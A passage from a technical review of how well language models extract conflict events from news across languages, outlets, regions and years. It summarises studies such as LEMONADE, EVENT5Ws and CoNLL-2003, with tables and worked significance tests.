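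Comparing two models gives clearer evidence of weakness in a language, because both are scored on the same articles and labels. Moving from GPT-4o to Llama 3.1 8B lowers the score by 17.2 points in English, 33.6 in Burmese and 56.4 in Somali. Llama scores 24.0 in Somali, less than half the baseline of 49.4. A group that switches to a small model to save money should therefore test the model in its weakest language first, because an English test would show only a fraction of the loss.

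### Places, numbers and participants

In argument extraction, GPT-4o scored 84.6 overall with the better of the two prompting methods that Semnani and colleagues tried. Its scores ranged from 64.4 in Hebrew to 94.4 in Japanese, with 85.2 in English and 91.0 in Spanish. The label mix affects these scores too. For example, the codebook has no deaths field for peaceful protests, so the model rarely has to find a death toll in the Japanese articles. The researchers give no baseline for this subtask, so it is hard to tell how much of the 30-point range reflects language.

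Entity linking was much harder without training. The best zero-shot system, ZEST, scored 45.7, while Aya Expanse, a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters, scored 82.7 after fine-tuning. ZEST uses GPT-4o to write short descriptions of the likely participants and searches the database for similar entries. It then checks each candidate against the article and assigns it a role, such as attacker or victim.

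Fine-tuning helped mainly with participants that the model had already met in training:

| System | All | Seen in training data | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse, fine-tuned | 82.7 | 84.5 | 12.6 |
| ZEST with GPT-4o, zero-shot | 45.7 | 48.9 | 20.0 |
| OneNet with GPT-4o, zero-shot | 23.7 | 23.2 | 30.4 |

The training articles never mention 44.3% of the distinct participants in the development and test sets. These participants barely affect the overall score of 82.7, presumably because most of them come up only once or twice. But a new armed group may be what a conflict monitor most needs to notice.

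Lack of training explains only part of the fall from 84.5 to 12.6. ZEST wasn't trained on any of the participants, and its score still fell from 48.9 to 20.0, so the unseen participants must be harder for other reasons, such as being more obscure. OneNet, which looks for names in the text and then links them, did better on unseen participants than on seen ones. It did very badly on generic participants such as "Students" (10.5, against 37.2 for specific groups), which are likely to be common among those seen in training.

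The best score on unseen participants was only 30.4. The monitoring group could have the model copy each actor's name from the article and have a person match any name not yet in the group's database.

### What newer models have changed

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of LEMONADE on models released in 2026. The closest recent evidence concerns a simpler task. *Universal NER v2* (Blevins, Mayhew and colleagues, 2026) tested how well three models from 2025 (GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite) marked the names of people, places and organisations in 19 test sets. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, with an average F1 of 0.497 against the human labels, while human annotators scored 0.741 against each other.

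Several of these test sets contain translations of the same sentences, but whether the models marked too many or too few names still depended on the language. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite usually marked 30% to 90% more names than people did. In English, for example, people marked 682 names and GPT-5 Mini marked 1,262. In Korean, however, all three models marked 30% to 60% fewer names than people did.

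F1 can hide such a reversal. If GPT-5 Mini had found all 682 English names, its 580 extra answers would still have limited its F1 to 0.70. A model that marked only half the names, all correctly, would have an F1 of 0.67. These scores are close, but the first model would add many false actors to a database, while the second would omit half the real ones. The monitoring group should therefore report precision and recall separately for each language.

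These results probably understate what current models can do. Blevins and colleagues chose the models partly for their low cost and deliberately didn't adjust the prompt. The models also broke some special labelling rules, such as one that countries should be labelled as organisations rather than places. A model can break such a rule even when it reads the sentence correctly.

The few 2026 tests on events are too small to settle the matter. Bongard and colleagues used OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B on only six articles per language. On LEMONADE, stronger models had smaller differences between languages. That trend may well have continued, but there is too little evidence to rely on it for Somali or Burmese.

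### Instructions in English or in the article's language

The monitoring group wrote its instructions and codebook in English, and the simplest option is to keep them and attach the Spanish article. This can work very well on an easy task. *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) linked articles to known disasters and terrorist attacks by giving GPT-3.5 the headline and first three sentences in the original language and asking a question in English, such as whether the text discussed a recent storm in India. Average F1 was 94.0 for English articles, 95.2 for French and 96.8 for Spanish.

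A yes-or-no question about a storm is far easier than filling in a record, though. The researchers had also selected the articles beforehand by date and by keywords in each language, and they scored the system only on events with at least 30 such articles. The scores still show that a model can understand a Spanish or French text when the question is in English, but not that GPT-3.5 was better at Spanish, since the three languages had different articles.

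Studies that change only the language of the instructions have found small effects in both directions. None of them tested event extraction.

- *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (2025) compared English system prompts with prompts in the language of the question. English was slightly worse on average, and accuracy varied more between languages.
- *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025) had models match social media posts with claims that fact-checkers had already examined. Zero-shot, English instructions generally worked better than instructions in the language of the post. But one model, Gemma3 12B, did better with the post's language under most of the other prompting methods.
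- *The Role of Prompt Language and Translation-Theory-Driven Prompts in Large Language Models* (2026) had GPT-5.2 translate journalism between Spanish and Chinese. Average quality scores were 8.33 with English prompts, 8.33 with Spanish and 8.20 with Chinese.

The choice of prompt language may matter more in languages with little text online. In a grammar test, *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) found that prompting a model in the language being tested raised accuracy most in such languages. However, it measured the gain against the probabilities the model assigned without instructions, so the result doesn't show how much better a native prompt is than an English one.

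For Spanish, the group can start with English instructions and try a Spanish version on a pilot sample. It should write several versions in each language, because just reversing the order of the codebook's entries changed about a fifth of the answers in the study by He and colleagues. With only one prompt per language, the group couldn't tell whether a difference in results came from the language or the wording.

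The language of the question can have a much larger effect when the model has no article to read. In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) picked 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds from a conflict database. They gave GPT-3.5 the date and place of each strike and asked it 50 times in each side's language how many people the strike had killed. The estimates were 34% lower on average in Hebrew than in Arabic, and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish. The model was also more likely to deny the strike or describe a different event when asked in the attacker's language. GPT-4 showed the same pattern in a small test on ten strikes from each conflict.

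The higher figures weren't more accurate. For the strikes that Arabic newspapers had covered, the model's Arabic estimates were well above the newspapers' death tolls, which matched the conflict database. Steinert and Kazenwadel think the model confused the strikes with deadlier, better-known ones or with running totals for the whole conflict.

This test measured what the model remembered, so it doesn't show that a Hebrew prompt would make a model misread "seven dead" in an attached article. The danger for extraction is in articles that give no death toll, where a model might fill the blank from memory and the language of the prompt could affect the number. The monitoring group can check for this by running both prompts on articles without a death toll and counting how often each one produces a number.

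### Translate first, or extract directly

A group that trusts its English system might prefer to translate every article into English first, as was common with older systems. Thapa, Adhikari and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Applications of Automated Extraction of Socio-political Events*, warn that translation errors can lead to missed or wrong events, especially if they alter names or the verbs that describe the event. For example, a system could mistake an "armed strike", the literal translation of *paro armado*, for a military attack.

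A correct translation can also lose information. If gunmen kill *tres maestras*, the feminine Spanish noun shows that all three teachers were women. The natural English translation is "three teachers", so a model given only the English can't extract the victims' gender.

*Balancing Natural Language Processing Accuracy and Normalisation in Extracting Medical Insights* (2025) used Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B to extract facts from Polish medical texts and from English translations of them. Translation lowered both models' accuracy on the patient's sex, because the English text no longer contained it. But it improved the extraction of drug names, raising Gemma's average score from 0.609 to 0.740 and Llama's from 0.858 to 0.887. Polish nouns change their endings, which probably made the drug names harder to recognise in the original texts. The names of people and towns change in the same way in Polish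 and Ukrainian news.

In *Automatic Extraction of Structured Information from Brain MRI Reports* (2026), a model extracted most findings about equally well from Dutch reports and from English translations by Llama 3.1. The exception was "splinter infarct", a type of small stroke. Accuracy on it fell from 66% in Dutch to 37% in translation, and returned to 65% once the researchers told the translator which English term to use. Any pipeline that translates news articles before extracting facts could easily include a similar short glossary of armed groups and terms such as *paro armado*.

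Translation may do more harm to local knowledge than to individual words. *CulturALL* (2026) tested models in 14 languages on questions set in particular cultures. In one comparison, accuracy was 36.4% with English translations, about eight points lower than with the original questions. These weren't extraction tasks, but regional news also depends on local references that a translator can lose.

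Most of this evidence comes from medicine and from fairly small models, so the monitoring group should compare the two methods itself. It can run both on the same Spanish articles and score them against the same gold labels. Suppose it uses 300 articles, each about a different event, and looks at the event type:

| | Translation right | Translation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct right** | 230 | 24 |
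| **Direct wrong** | 12 | 34 |

Direct extraction gets 254 right (84.7%) and translation gets 242 right (80.7%). Only the 36 articles on which the methods differ help to decide between them. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, asks whether a split of 24 to 12 could easily be chance:

$$z = \frac{24 - 12}{\sqrt{24 + 12}} = 2.0$$

This is just above the usual threshold of 1.96. If the group had used different articles for each method, the same four-point difference would have given a *z* of only about 1.3.

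The group should repeat the comparison for each field, since the Polish results suggest that translation can help with one field and harm another. It must also match place names through a database of places, as Semnani and colleagues did with OpenStreetMap. Otherwise, a translated name such as "Seville" would count as an error when the gold label is "Sevilla".

### Fine-tuning on one language or several

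Semnani and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning on thousands of English labels also improves results in other languages. They fine-tuned Aya Expanse on different parts of the LEMONADE training set. The table gives end-to-end F1, with the best zero-shot system for comparison.

| Training articles | All languages | English |
|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-4o with ZEST) | 58.3 | 55.9 |
| 1% of the training set, about 200 | 57.9 | 48.9 |
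| 5%, about 1,000 | 65.5 | 59.2 |
| 10%, about 2,100 | 68.2 | 65.0 |
| All the English articles, 4,593 | 64.0 | 71.3 |
| All languages, 21,416 | 78.4 | 71.6 |

Training only on English lowered the overall score by 14.4 points but left the English score almost unchanged, so a test in English alone would not have detected the drop. The English articles still helped in other languages, since the resulting score of 64.0 was higher than the best zero-shot score. But training on about 1,000 articles spread across the languages gave a slightly higher overall score than training on 4,593 English ones. For someone who has a fixed budget and needs many languages, it is better to label a few articles in each.

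Some of the 14.4 points probably have little to do with language. Korean articles are mostly about Korean groups, which English articles seldom mention, and fine-tuned models did very badly on participants that weren't in their training data. The English articles also have a different mix of event types. The researchers would have had to train on translations of the same articles to isolate the effect of language.

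Fine-tuning isn't always the best choice for languages with little labelled data. In Somali, with 251 training articles, the best fine-tuned model scored 74.6 on event types, while GPT-4o scored 80.4 without fine-tuning. GPT-4o was also slightly ahead in Burmese and Hebrew.

If a language has no training data, accuracy in it depends on which other language the model is trained on. In *Event Extraction in Basque*, Zubillaga, Sainz and colleagues (2024) trained a small multilingual model, XLM-RoBERTa, on one of eight languages at a time and tested it on Basque Wikipedia articles. Each language had the same number of labels, except that Spanish had fewer for arguments. The table shows F1 for the words that signal an event and for its arguments, averaged over three training runs.

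| Training language | Events | Arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Polish | 46.4 | 10.3 |
| Turkish | 44.5 | 14.8 |
| Spanish | 43.7 | 2.9 |
| English | 42.7 | 13.9 |
| Korean | 21.6 | 15.0 |
| Japanese | 5.7 | 11.0 |
| All eight | 55.6 | 28.1 |

No single training language was best at both tasks. Spanish did not do best, although the researchers had expected it to because of its centuries of contact with Basque. Across 72 language pairs, a shared script and similar word structure helped most with finding names and events, while similar word order helped most with arguments. Training on all eight languages worked better for both tasks than training on any one of them, although some of the advantage may come from having more examples in total.

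The data behind these results also show how labels can differ between languages. The data for the eight training languages come from *MEE* (Pouran Ben Veyseh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022), which used a separate team of annotators for each language. The Portuguese team marked 12,329 arguments for 1,953 events, or about 6.3 per event. The Spanish team marked 802 for 6,064 events, or about 0.13 per event. The languages are closely related and the articles came from the same Wikipedia categories, so the nearly fiftyfold difference probably reflects how the teams worked. Agreement within each team was high (about 0.8), but that doesn't measure consistency between teams. The monitoring group should have at least one bilingual annotator label articles in both languages.

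More recent results from a different task also favour training on a mixture of languages. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) fine-tuned models to grade text in English, Spanish and Basque, and measured how well their grades correlated with reference grades. For a distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model, training on English alone gave correlations of 0.84 in English, 0.77 in Spanish and 0.59 in Basque. Training on all three gave 0.80, 0.78 and 0.76. Latxa, a model already adapted to Basque, reached 0.77 in Basque after training on English alone. The monitoring group would probably see a smaller benefit, because Spanish is already well represented in most models.

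A group that can't afford to retrain a model may still be able to adjust the cut-off, the score above which an article is flagged. *Narratives to Numbers* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on English news to detect articles about uncertainty over economic policy, then applied it to other languages. The model's scores tended to be higher in some languages than in others, so a cut-off chosen for English would have flagged too many articles in some languages and too few in others. The researchers chose a new cut-off for each language, using translated US articles with known labels. The monitoring group would do better to set its cut-off using a few hundred labelled articles from the Spanish regional papers themselves.

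## Testing across news outlets, regions and writing styles

Suppose a monitoring group found that a model's accuracy was nine points lower on regional papers than on national ones, but only one point lower in Spanish than in English. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible. Even when two papers report the same event in the same language, the facts can be much harder to extract from one than from the other.

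### What differs between outlets

The invented report of the Dorvale attack named the town and gave the death toll in its first sentence. A regional paper might describe the same attack like this:

> Traders at the Old Bridge had barely laid out their yams when the hill boys rode in again. Families buried five people before dark. Two more died on the way to the clinic, and the market will stay shut until the chiefs have met.

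A local reader knows the Old Bridge market is in Dorvale, but a model has to infer or guess that. "The hill boys" may or may not be the Kesh Liberation Front. The number seven never appears, so the model has to add five and two. The text also has no date, so the model needs the one on the web page.

News agencies usually put the most important facts first, and many newspapers do the same. In *EVENT5Ws*, Sharma, Samal and colleagues (2026) checked 74 reports from Indian newspapers and found the main event in the first five sentences of 97.3% of them. Giving a model only the opening of each article to save money would lose little on reports like these, but it might cut off the death toll in a regional story about a long court case.

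Local place names cause a different problem. One of the Indian reports, about an earthquake, mentions Khuded, Vikramgad, Palghar and Mumbai. The right answer is Khuded, the most precise location, but a model that doesn't know the area could easily choose Mumbai because it is famous. Vela-Tambo, Gracia and Dominguez-Castro (2025) point out in *CienaLLM* that Spanish reports on drought often name a river or reservoir and leave the reader to work out the province. For their study, an expert identified the affected provinces in 100 articles from El País. The median was one province per article, but some national reports had all 50.

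Missing background knowledge slows people down too. Sharma and colleagues timed their coders, who knew India well, as they marked places and dates in 150 Indian and 150 Mexican articles. The coders averaged 44 seconds per Indian article and 69 per Mexican one, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The experiment measured speed, not accuracy, but it suggests that regional papers are hard partly because their journalists expect readers to know the background.

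### Getting the article off the page

Software has to separate an article from the menus, advertisements and links around it before a model can read it. Every publisher lays out its pages differently, and a mistake in this step can look like the model misread the article. The 2008 panic over United Airlines began with a page where the only date shown was the current one.

In *news-crawler-LM*, Stolzenburg, Golde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model to turn the code of a news page into clean text, or into a record with fields such as headline, author, date and body. They tested it on 100 pages from each of ten publishers that were absent from the training data. The model scored 0.75 for overlap with the reference text, on a scale from 0 to 1, while two rule-based programs scored 0.67 to 0.68. Qwen2.5-32B, a much larger general model from 2024, scored 0.17 zero-shot. When the models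 were asked for a record instead of plain text, 53% of the fine-tuned model's answers and 14% of Qwen's were in a format that software could read.

This comparison favours the fine-tuned model. The reference texts came from Fundus, a library of hand-written rules for individual publishers, and the model had learned to copy Fundus's choices about what to keep. Stolzenburg and colleagues also give no score on publishers from the model's training data, so their results don't show how much accuracy it loses on new ones.

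The monitoring group can measure how much page layout reduces accuracy by running its extraction prompt on the text its software collected from 100 regional articles, then on text a person copied by hand from the same pages. Any difference in accuracy comes from the layout, since the articles are the same.

### From Indian newspapers to American and British ones

EVENT5Ws contains 10,000 English-language reports that seven Indian newspapers published between 2015 and 2019. For each report, student coders marked what the main event was, who was responsible, and where, when and why it happened. They saw only the title and the first five sentences.

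Three of the seven papers, The Times of India, The Hindu and The Economic Times, supplied 91% of the reports. Sharma and colleagues split the reports at random, so all seven papers appear in both the training and test sets. The 1,000 test reports include 26 from the Assam Tribune, two from the Kashmir Observer and one from Incredible Orissa. A score on this test set mostly measures accuracy on the three national papers that also supply most of the training data, and wire copy shared between papers could raise the score further. The full collection has 2,857 reports from Incredible Orissa, so the researchers could have tested on an equal number from each paper.

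Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned T5 Large, an older and fairly small language model, on these reports and tested it on 96 articles from American and British newspapers to see whether the training helps elsewhere. They compared it with Giveme5W1H, a rule-based system built using similar articles. The table shows F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Field | T5, exact match | Giveme5W1H, exact match | T5, word overlap | Giveme5W1H, word overlap |
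|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where | 39.0 | 18.2 | 62.2 | 37.1 |
| When | 29.0 | 28.4 | 46.5 | 40.9 |
| Who | 45.7 | 22.9 | 81.9 | 52.5 |
| What | 22.5 | 5.1 | 61.5 | 32.2 |
| Why | 4.2 | 0.0 | 43.9 | 6.1 |

Some of what T5 learned from Indian reports clearly carried over to other news. Before fine-tuning, it scored zero on all five fields of the Indian test set, and five worked examples in the prompt barely helped. After fine-tuning on Indian reports, it beat the rule-based system on the kind of article that system was built for, except on the "when" field. The 0.6-point lead there is too small to show which system is better, because a score of 29 on only 96 articles has a margin of error of about nine points.

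Sharma and colleagues conclude that T5 "generalizes effectively", but they don't give the fine-tuned model's score on the 1,000 Indian test reports, so we can't tell how much accuracy it lost on American and British papers. Its score of 39 for "where" on those papers would be a drop of 1 point if it had scored 40 on the Indian reports, but 31 points if it had scored 70. The study does show an advantage over another system.

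The other models' scores can't supply the missing comparison. Llama 3.1 70B scored 63.3 for "when" on the Indian reports with five examples in the prompt, while T5 scored 29.0 on a different set of articles, so the gap could come from the models, the articles or both.

Even if the missing score were available, the labels would complicate the comparison. The Indian coders found a reason for the event in 44.5% of reports. According to the counts in *ANCHOR* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), 84.4% of articles in the American and British set have one. A model trained on the Indian labels has learned to leave "why" blank more than half the time, which may help explain why T5 found only 2.6% of the reasons in the new articles under exact match. Some of those reasons may also come later in the article than the five sentences T5 saw in training.

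The large differences between exact match and word overlap scores support the same conclusion. For "who", T5's score rises from 45.7 to 81.9 when partial answers count. The model probably often found the right person but copied a longer or shorter version of the name than the coders did.

### Protest reports from India and China

*Overview of CLEF 2019 Lab ProtestNews* (Hürriyetoğlu, Yörük and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2019 contest that tested the same systems on news from two countries. The organizers gave research teams English-language news from India for training, then tested their systems on news from India and China. The teams had to identify articles about protests, then the sentences that described the protests, then the words that gave the details. Most submissions did significantly worse on the articles from China.

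Language can't explain the drop, because all the articles were in English. But the outlets were very different. *Analyzing the Generalizability of Deep Contextualized Language Representations For Text Classification* (2023) lists four Indian dailies on one side and, on the other, the South China Morning Post and People's Daily, the official newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party.

Protest articles also made up 22% of the Indian set but only 5% of the Chinese set, a difference that lowers F1 in the Chinese set even if a system classifies articles from both countries equally well. For example, a system that finds 85% of protest articles and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would have an F1 of 0.84 in India and 0.61 in China. The real systems may also have classified the Chinese articles less accurately, but a lower F1 alone wouldn't show this. A fairer test would compare the detection and false-flag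 rates, or use the same share of protest articles for both countries.

*Cross-context News Corpus for Protest Events related Knowledge Base Construction* (2020), from the same research programme, estimates that about 10% of the articles labelled as protest news describe a protest outside the country under study. If a report doesn't name the country, a model that defaults to the newspaper's home country will assign some foreign protests to the wrong country, which makes counts by country less accurate.

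These systems came before today's large language models, so the results justify testing across countries but don't show how much accuracy a current model would lose.

### Nigeria and Cameroon

In the best recent comparison of two regions, Muki and Owolabi gave six models 1,000 ACLED records each from Nigeria and Cameroon. The models had to choose one of six event types for every record. The table shows their accuracy in percent.

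| Model | Nigeria | Cameroon | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 76.0 | 66.2 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.5 | 68.8 | 9.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 79.3 | 69.9 | 9.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 65.4 | 61.8 | 3.6 |
| AfroConfliBERT (fine-tuned) | 97.2 | 94.3 | 2.9 |
| AfroConfliLLAMA (fine-tuned) | 97.0 | 96.4 | 0.6 |

Every model was less accurate on Cameroon, although the differences for Gemma and AfroConfliLLAMA are small enough to be due to chance. Accuracy fell least for the two fine-tuned models. They were trained on 81,104 ACLED records of African conflicts, which probably included some from Cameroon.

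The models read only short English notes, which ACLED's researchers write about each event after reading the local press, and not the newspaper articles themselves. Much of Cameroon's press publishes in French, but the notes remove differences in language, page layout, house style and the order of facts. The study therefore compares two conflicts described in a similar style. The gap between the countries could be larger or smaller for a system that reads the original newspapers.

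Part of the gap may come from the zero-shot prompt, which named ACLED's event categories without defining them. In Cameroon, the models often chose "violence against civilians" for events that ACLED codes as "strategic developments", a category that includes arrests, curfews and new checkpoints. Without the definitions, a model could reasonably make that choice for a report of soldiers detaining villagers. The omission will then make news from a country with many such reports look harder to classify than it is.

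The mix of event types also differed, with 339 battles and 362 attacks on civilians in the Cameroon sample, against 409 and 273 in Nigeria. But this can't be the whole explanation, because some error rates were higher in Cameroon even within a single event type. Gemma misclassified 18.3% of battles as attacks on civilians in Cameroon and 11.3% in Nigeria, and Llama misclassified 10.3% and 6.1%.

Adding worked examples from the two countries to the prompt didn't reliably reduce this error. With three examples of each event type, Gemma's rate in Cameroon fell from 18.3% to 6.5%, but with five it rose to 10.0%. OLMo's rate went from 4.1% with no examples to 3.2% with three per type and 11.2% with five. A group that adds local examples to its prompt should therefore test the new prompt before using it.

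A confidence threshold didn't transfer well either. Many groups let a model label the articles it is confident about and send the rest to a person. A little over half of the records in each country met a threshold of 0.9 on Mistral's calibrated scores. Mistral got 94.6% of those right in Nigeria but only 81.1% in Cameroon. A group that had set the threshold on Nigerian data and used it in Cameroon would have accepted more than three times as many errors as it expected.

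### Loaded phrases

Newspapers also differ in how they judge the people they write about. A government paper may describe an army raid as a security operation, while an opposition paper calls the same raid unprovoked. To test how much such wording affects a model's labels, Muki and Owolabi added phrases to the notes and counted how often the label changed.

The paper's summary gives label-change rates of up to 66.7% in Cameroon and 34.2% in Nigeria, but the figures measure different things. The Cameroon figure is for one phrase, "violating human rights", and the label changed in four of only six trials across all the models, with a confidence interval of 22% to 96%. The Nigeria figure is for several disapproving phrases and a single model, OLMo, whose labels changed in 13 of 38 trials. OLMo's rate for the same kind of phrase in Cameroon was 37.5%, so there is little sign that these phrases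 affected its labels more in one country than in the other.

Two phrases had 114 trials in each country, which allows a better comparison. The researchers also made neutral edits, such as changing "said" to "stated" or "Monday" to "Tuesday", to see how often labels change for no good reason.

| Edit | Labels changed, Nigeria | Labels changed, Cameroon |
|---|---|---|
| "Unprovoked" | 21.1% | 16.7% |
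| "Using excessive force" | 19.3% | 14.9% |
| Neutral edits | 4.4% | 12.2% |

In Nigeria, the disapproving phrases changed four to five times as many labels as neutral edits did. In Cameroon, the labels were already so unstable that the effect of the phrases can't be clearly distinguished from noise. Without the neutral edits for comparison, the results for the two countries would have looked similar.

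Some of the changes may be defensible. A reader who learns that soldiers were "violating human rights" may conclude that the victims were civilians, which would change the correct label. But mentioning a day of the week should never change the label from a battle to an attack on civilians. Attributing the report to "state media" changed only 7.4% of labels in Nigeria. A later section covers the separate problem of what models assume about particular actors, regardless of the wording.

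The edits rarely changed AfroConfliBERT's labels. None of them changed a label in Cameroon, and disapproving phrases changed 7.9% of labels in Nigeria. Fine-tuning on thousands of records may have taught the model to rely on what happened and ignore the commentary. However, it was trained on notes in ACLED's restrained style, and its labels have not been tested for the same stability on emotional newspaper prose.

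### From news to hospital notes

*Evaluating Multi-Dimensional Generalization of Large Language Models in Temporal Extraction Tasks* (Iqbal, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) examines how far the writing style can change before a good result on news stops being useful. It tested six models with seven styles of prompt, for a total of 42 configurations. The models had to mark every time expression, such as "Monday", and every event expression, such as "announced". This is simpler than filling in a whole record, but a model can't fill in a record for an event it misses.

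The researchers started with single sentences from news articles. In one test they replaced names and unusual words, so "Macao" became "Myfiu". In another, GPT-4.1 reworded the sentences and added spelling errors. They also used whole news articles and, as the largest change, hospital notes. The table shows the average of the F1 scores they report for the six models when all the worked examples in the prompt came from news.

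| Text | Time expressions | Event expressions |
|---|---|---|
| News sentences | 79.3 | 72.5 |
| The same, with names and rare words replaced | 79.8 | 73.0 |
| The same, reworded with errors added | 78.0 | 51.3 |
| Whole news articles | 70.7 | 50.5 |
| Hospital notes | 82.5 | 28.3 |

Unfamiliar names did not hurt the models' performance on average, which is encouraging for anyone who works with regional papers. But the models only had to mark words in the text, not work out where Myfiu was. Obscure names cause the most trouble when events have to be placed on a map.

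Whole articles were much harder than single sentences from the same news collection. A test on short extracts can therefore overstate how well a system will do on full articles. Length may matter more for outlets that publish long features than for those that print short agency reports.

In hospital notes, the models found time expressions slightly more easily than in news, but they missed between 66.7% and 79.5% of the event expressions. The notes differ from news in what is labelled as an event as well as in writing style, and the labels probably explain a large part of that failure. The most common events in the news collection are words like "said", "talks" and "killed", while those in the hospital notes include "admission", "discharge" and "the floor". In one note about a patient who became unresponsive on the way to hospital, the gold labels include "the hospital" as an event. A model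 that has seen only examples from news has no way to guess that rule.

The configurations mostly kept their rankings when the changes were small. One that was clearly better than another on news sentences was likely to be better on the reworded sentences and whole articles too. The rankings did not hold for events in hospital notes. Two configurations tied for the highest score there, 0.45, after scoring only 0.46 and 0.50 on news, near the bottom of the list. Llama 4 Maverick, which had reached 0.82 on news with examples alone, fell to 0.23.

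Larger models didn't close the gap between news and hospital notes. With examples in the prompt, moving from a Mistral model with 3 billion parameters to one with 123 billion raised the event score on news from 0.68 to 0.82 but lowered the score on hospital notes from 0.44 to 0.32.

Small fine-tuned models lost accuracy even on time expressions. RoBERTa fell from 0.93 on news to 0.69 on hospital notes, and GPT-2 fell from 0.88 to 0.48. Most prompted models scored lower than these two on news and higher on the notes. The best system on the original test set may be a poor choice for a group that expects many unfamiliar sources.

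Regional newspapers are much more like national ones than hospital notes are, so these results don't imply that accuracy will fall sharply when the outlet changes. They suggest that the group can narrow down its list of models by testing them on national papers. It should still compare the last few candidates on regional articles.

### Articles that cover several events

Some outlets report one event per article, while others publish round-ups. Jiang and colleagues ran four open-weight models on nine collections of text in English, Spanish and Chinese, and asked them to extract who, what, when, where, why and how. One group of collections is English and Spanish news with a single labelled event per article, and another is Chinese military news with an average of 2.2 events.

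With a basic prompt, Gemma 4 12B had a precision of 38.4 and a recall of 68.8 on the English and Spanish news. On the military news, recall rose to 82.7 but precision fell to 24.1. The model gave about 3.4 answers for every correct answer in the gold labels, compared with 1.8 on the other news. The other three models also had lower precision on the military articles.

Extra events are a likely cause, because a model that lists everyone in a round-up will include people from the wrong event. But the language and the labelling changed too. People labelled the English and Spanish news, while AI agents labelled the military articles before a final check by hand. The scores also combine the articles within each group, so they can't show whether any single outlet was harder than the rest.

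This is a reason for the monitoring group to ask the model to list the events in an article first and then fill in one record for each. A model that treats the invented Dorvale report as a single event, for example, could add the twelve soldiers who died last month to the seven traders.

### Changing only the outlet

None of these comparisons changes only the outlet. Sharma and colleagues changed the countries and the coders, the protest contest changed the country and the label mix, and Muki and Owolabi didn't use newspaper text. Vela-Tambo and colleagues had drought articles from both El País and the regional publisher Grupo Z, but merged them into one test set.

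The monitoring group can compare outlets more fairly by choosing events that both a national and a regional paper covered. The event type, date and place are then the same in each pair, and only the reporting differs. Coders should label each article separately, because one paper may give a death toll that the other leaves out. The group should also drop pairs in which both papers printed the same agency story, since these would make the outlets look more alike than they are.

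Suppose it finds 200 such events and checks whether the model named the right event type:

| | Regional right | Regional wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **National right** | 156 | 24 |
| **National wrong** | 6 | 14 |

The model is right on 180 national articles (90%) and 162 regional ones (81%). McNemar's test gives

$$z = \frac{24 - 6}{\sqrt{24 + 6}} \approx 3.3$$

so the nine-point gap is very unlikely to be chance. The 24 events that the model got right only in the national paper are also the best place to look for a cause. Someone can read each pair side by side and note whether the regional version used a nickname, left out the town or put the attack in the eighth paragraph.

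National papers mostly cover larger events, so the pairs will contain few of the small clashes and local disputes that appear only in the regional press. Articles about these events may be the hardest for the model, and they are often the reason for monitoring regional papers. The group therefore still needs a random sample of regional articles to estimate the model's error rate on them.

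## Testing across years

The monitoring group's labelled articles end in 2019, but it wants to process news from 2026. Even if the language and newspapers stayed the same, the armed groups, officials and some of the vocabulary would differ. How much accuracy the model loses depends on whether the labelled examples, its pretraining data or both are out of date.

### Three dates

Every test across years involves the date of the article, the date of the labelled examples and the model's training cutoff. Suppose the examples in the prompt come from 2015–2019 and the model's training cutoff is early 2025. An article from 2026 is then at least six years newer than the examples and about a year newer than the latest pretraining data. If accuracy falls, either gap could be the cause.

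| Comparison | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| One system, test articles from different years | Article date | Examples and cutoff |
| Examples from different years, one set of test articles | Date of the examples | Articles and cutoff |
| Pretraining text from different years, one set of test articles | Cutoff | Articles and examples |

The first comparison measures the loss of accuracy that users will notice, but it can't identify the cause, because later articles are further from both the examples and the cutoff and may also be harder. In the other two comparisons, every version of the system reads the same articles, so harder articles can't explain a difference in accuracy.

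Because cutoffs are often blurry, a test of articles from before and after one should leave a wide margin between the two periods.

### Name taggers trained on 1996 news

The test with the longest time gap concerns name tagging, or marking the names of people, places, organisations and other things in a text. Researchers have compared name taggers for about 20 years on CoNLL-2003, a collection of labelled Reuters articles. The collection is named after a 2003 contest, but its test articles date from December 1996.

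Liu and Ritter (2022), in *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, built a test set to match the CoNLL-2003 one, using Reuters articles from 5–7 December 2020. Nearly all the original test articles come from the same three days of 1996. Each set contains about 46,500 words and punctuation marks. To check that they were following the original labelling style, they mixed old test articles in with the new ones and labelled both. Their labels for the old articles agreed with the originals at an F1 of 95.5.

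They then tested more than 20 models on both sets. All the models had learned name tagging from the old training articles, and all their pretraining data came from before December 2020. The table shows F1 for six of the models.

| Model | 1996 articles | 2020 articles | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-CRF | 91.0 | 72.6 | 18.4 |
| Stanford NLP | 88.3 | 76.6 | 11.7 |
| Flair | 92.5 | 87.3 | 5.2 |
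| BERT (Base) | 91.4 | 87.7 | 3.7 |
| RoBERTa (Base) | 92.1 | 93.1 | −1.0 |
| LUKE | 94.3 | 95.3 | −1.0 |

BiLSTM-CRF and BERT score equally well on the 1996 articles, but their scores are 15 points apart on the 2020 articles. RoBERTa and LUKE did no worse on the 2020 articles than on the 1996 ones, even though the labelled examples they were trained on were 24 years older.

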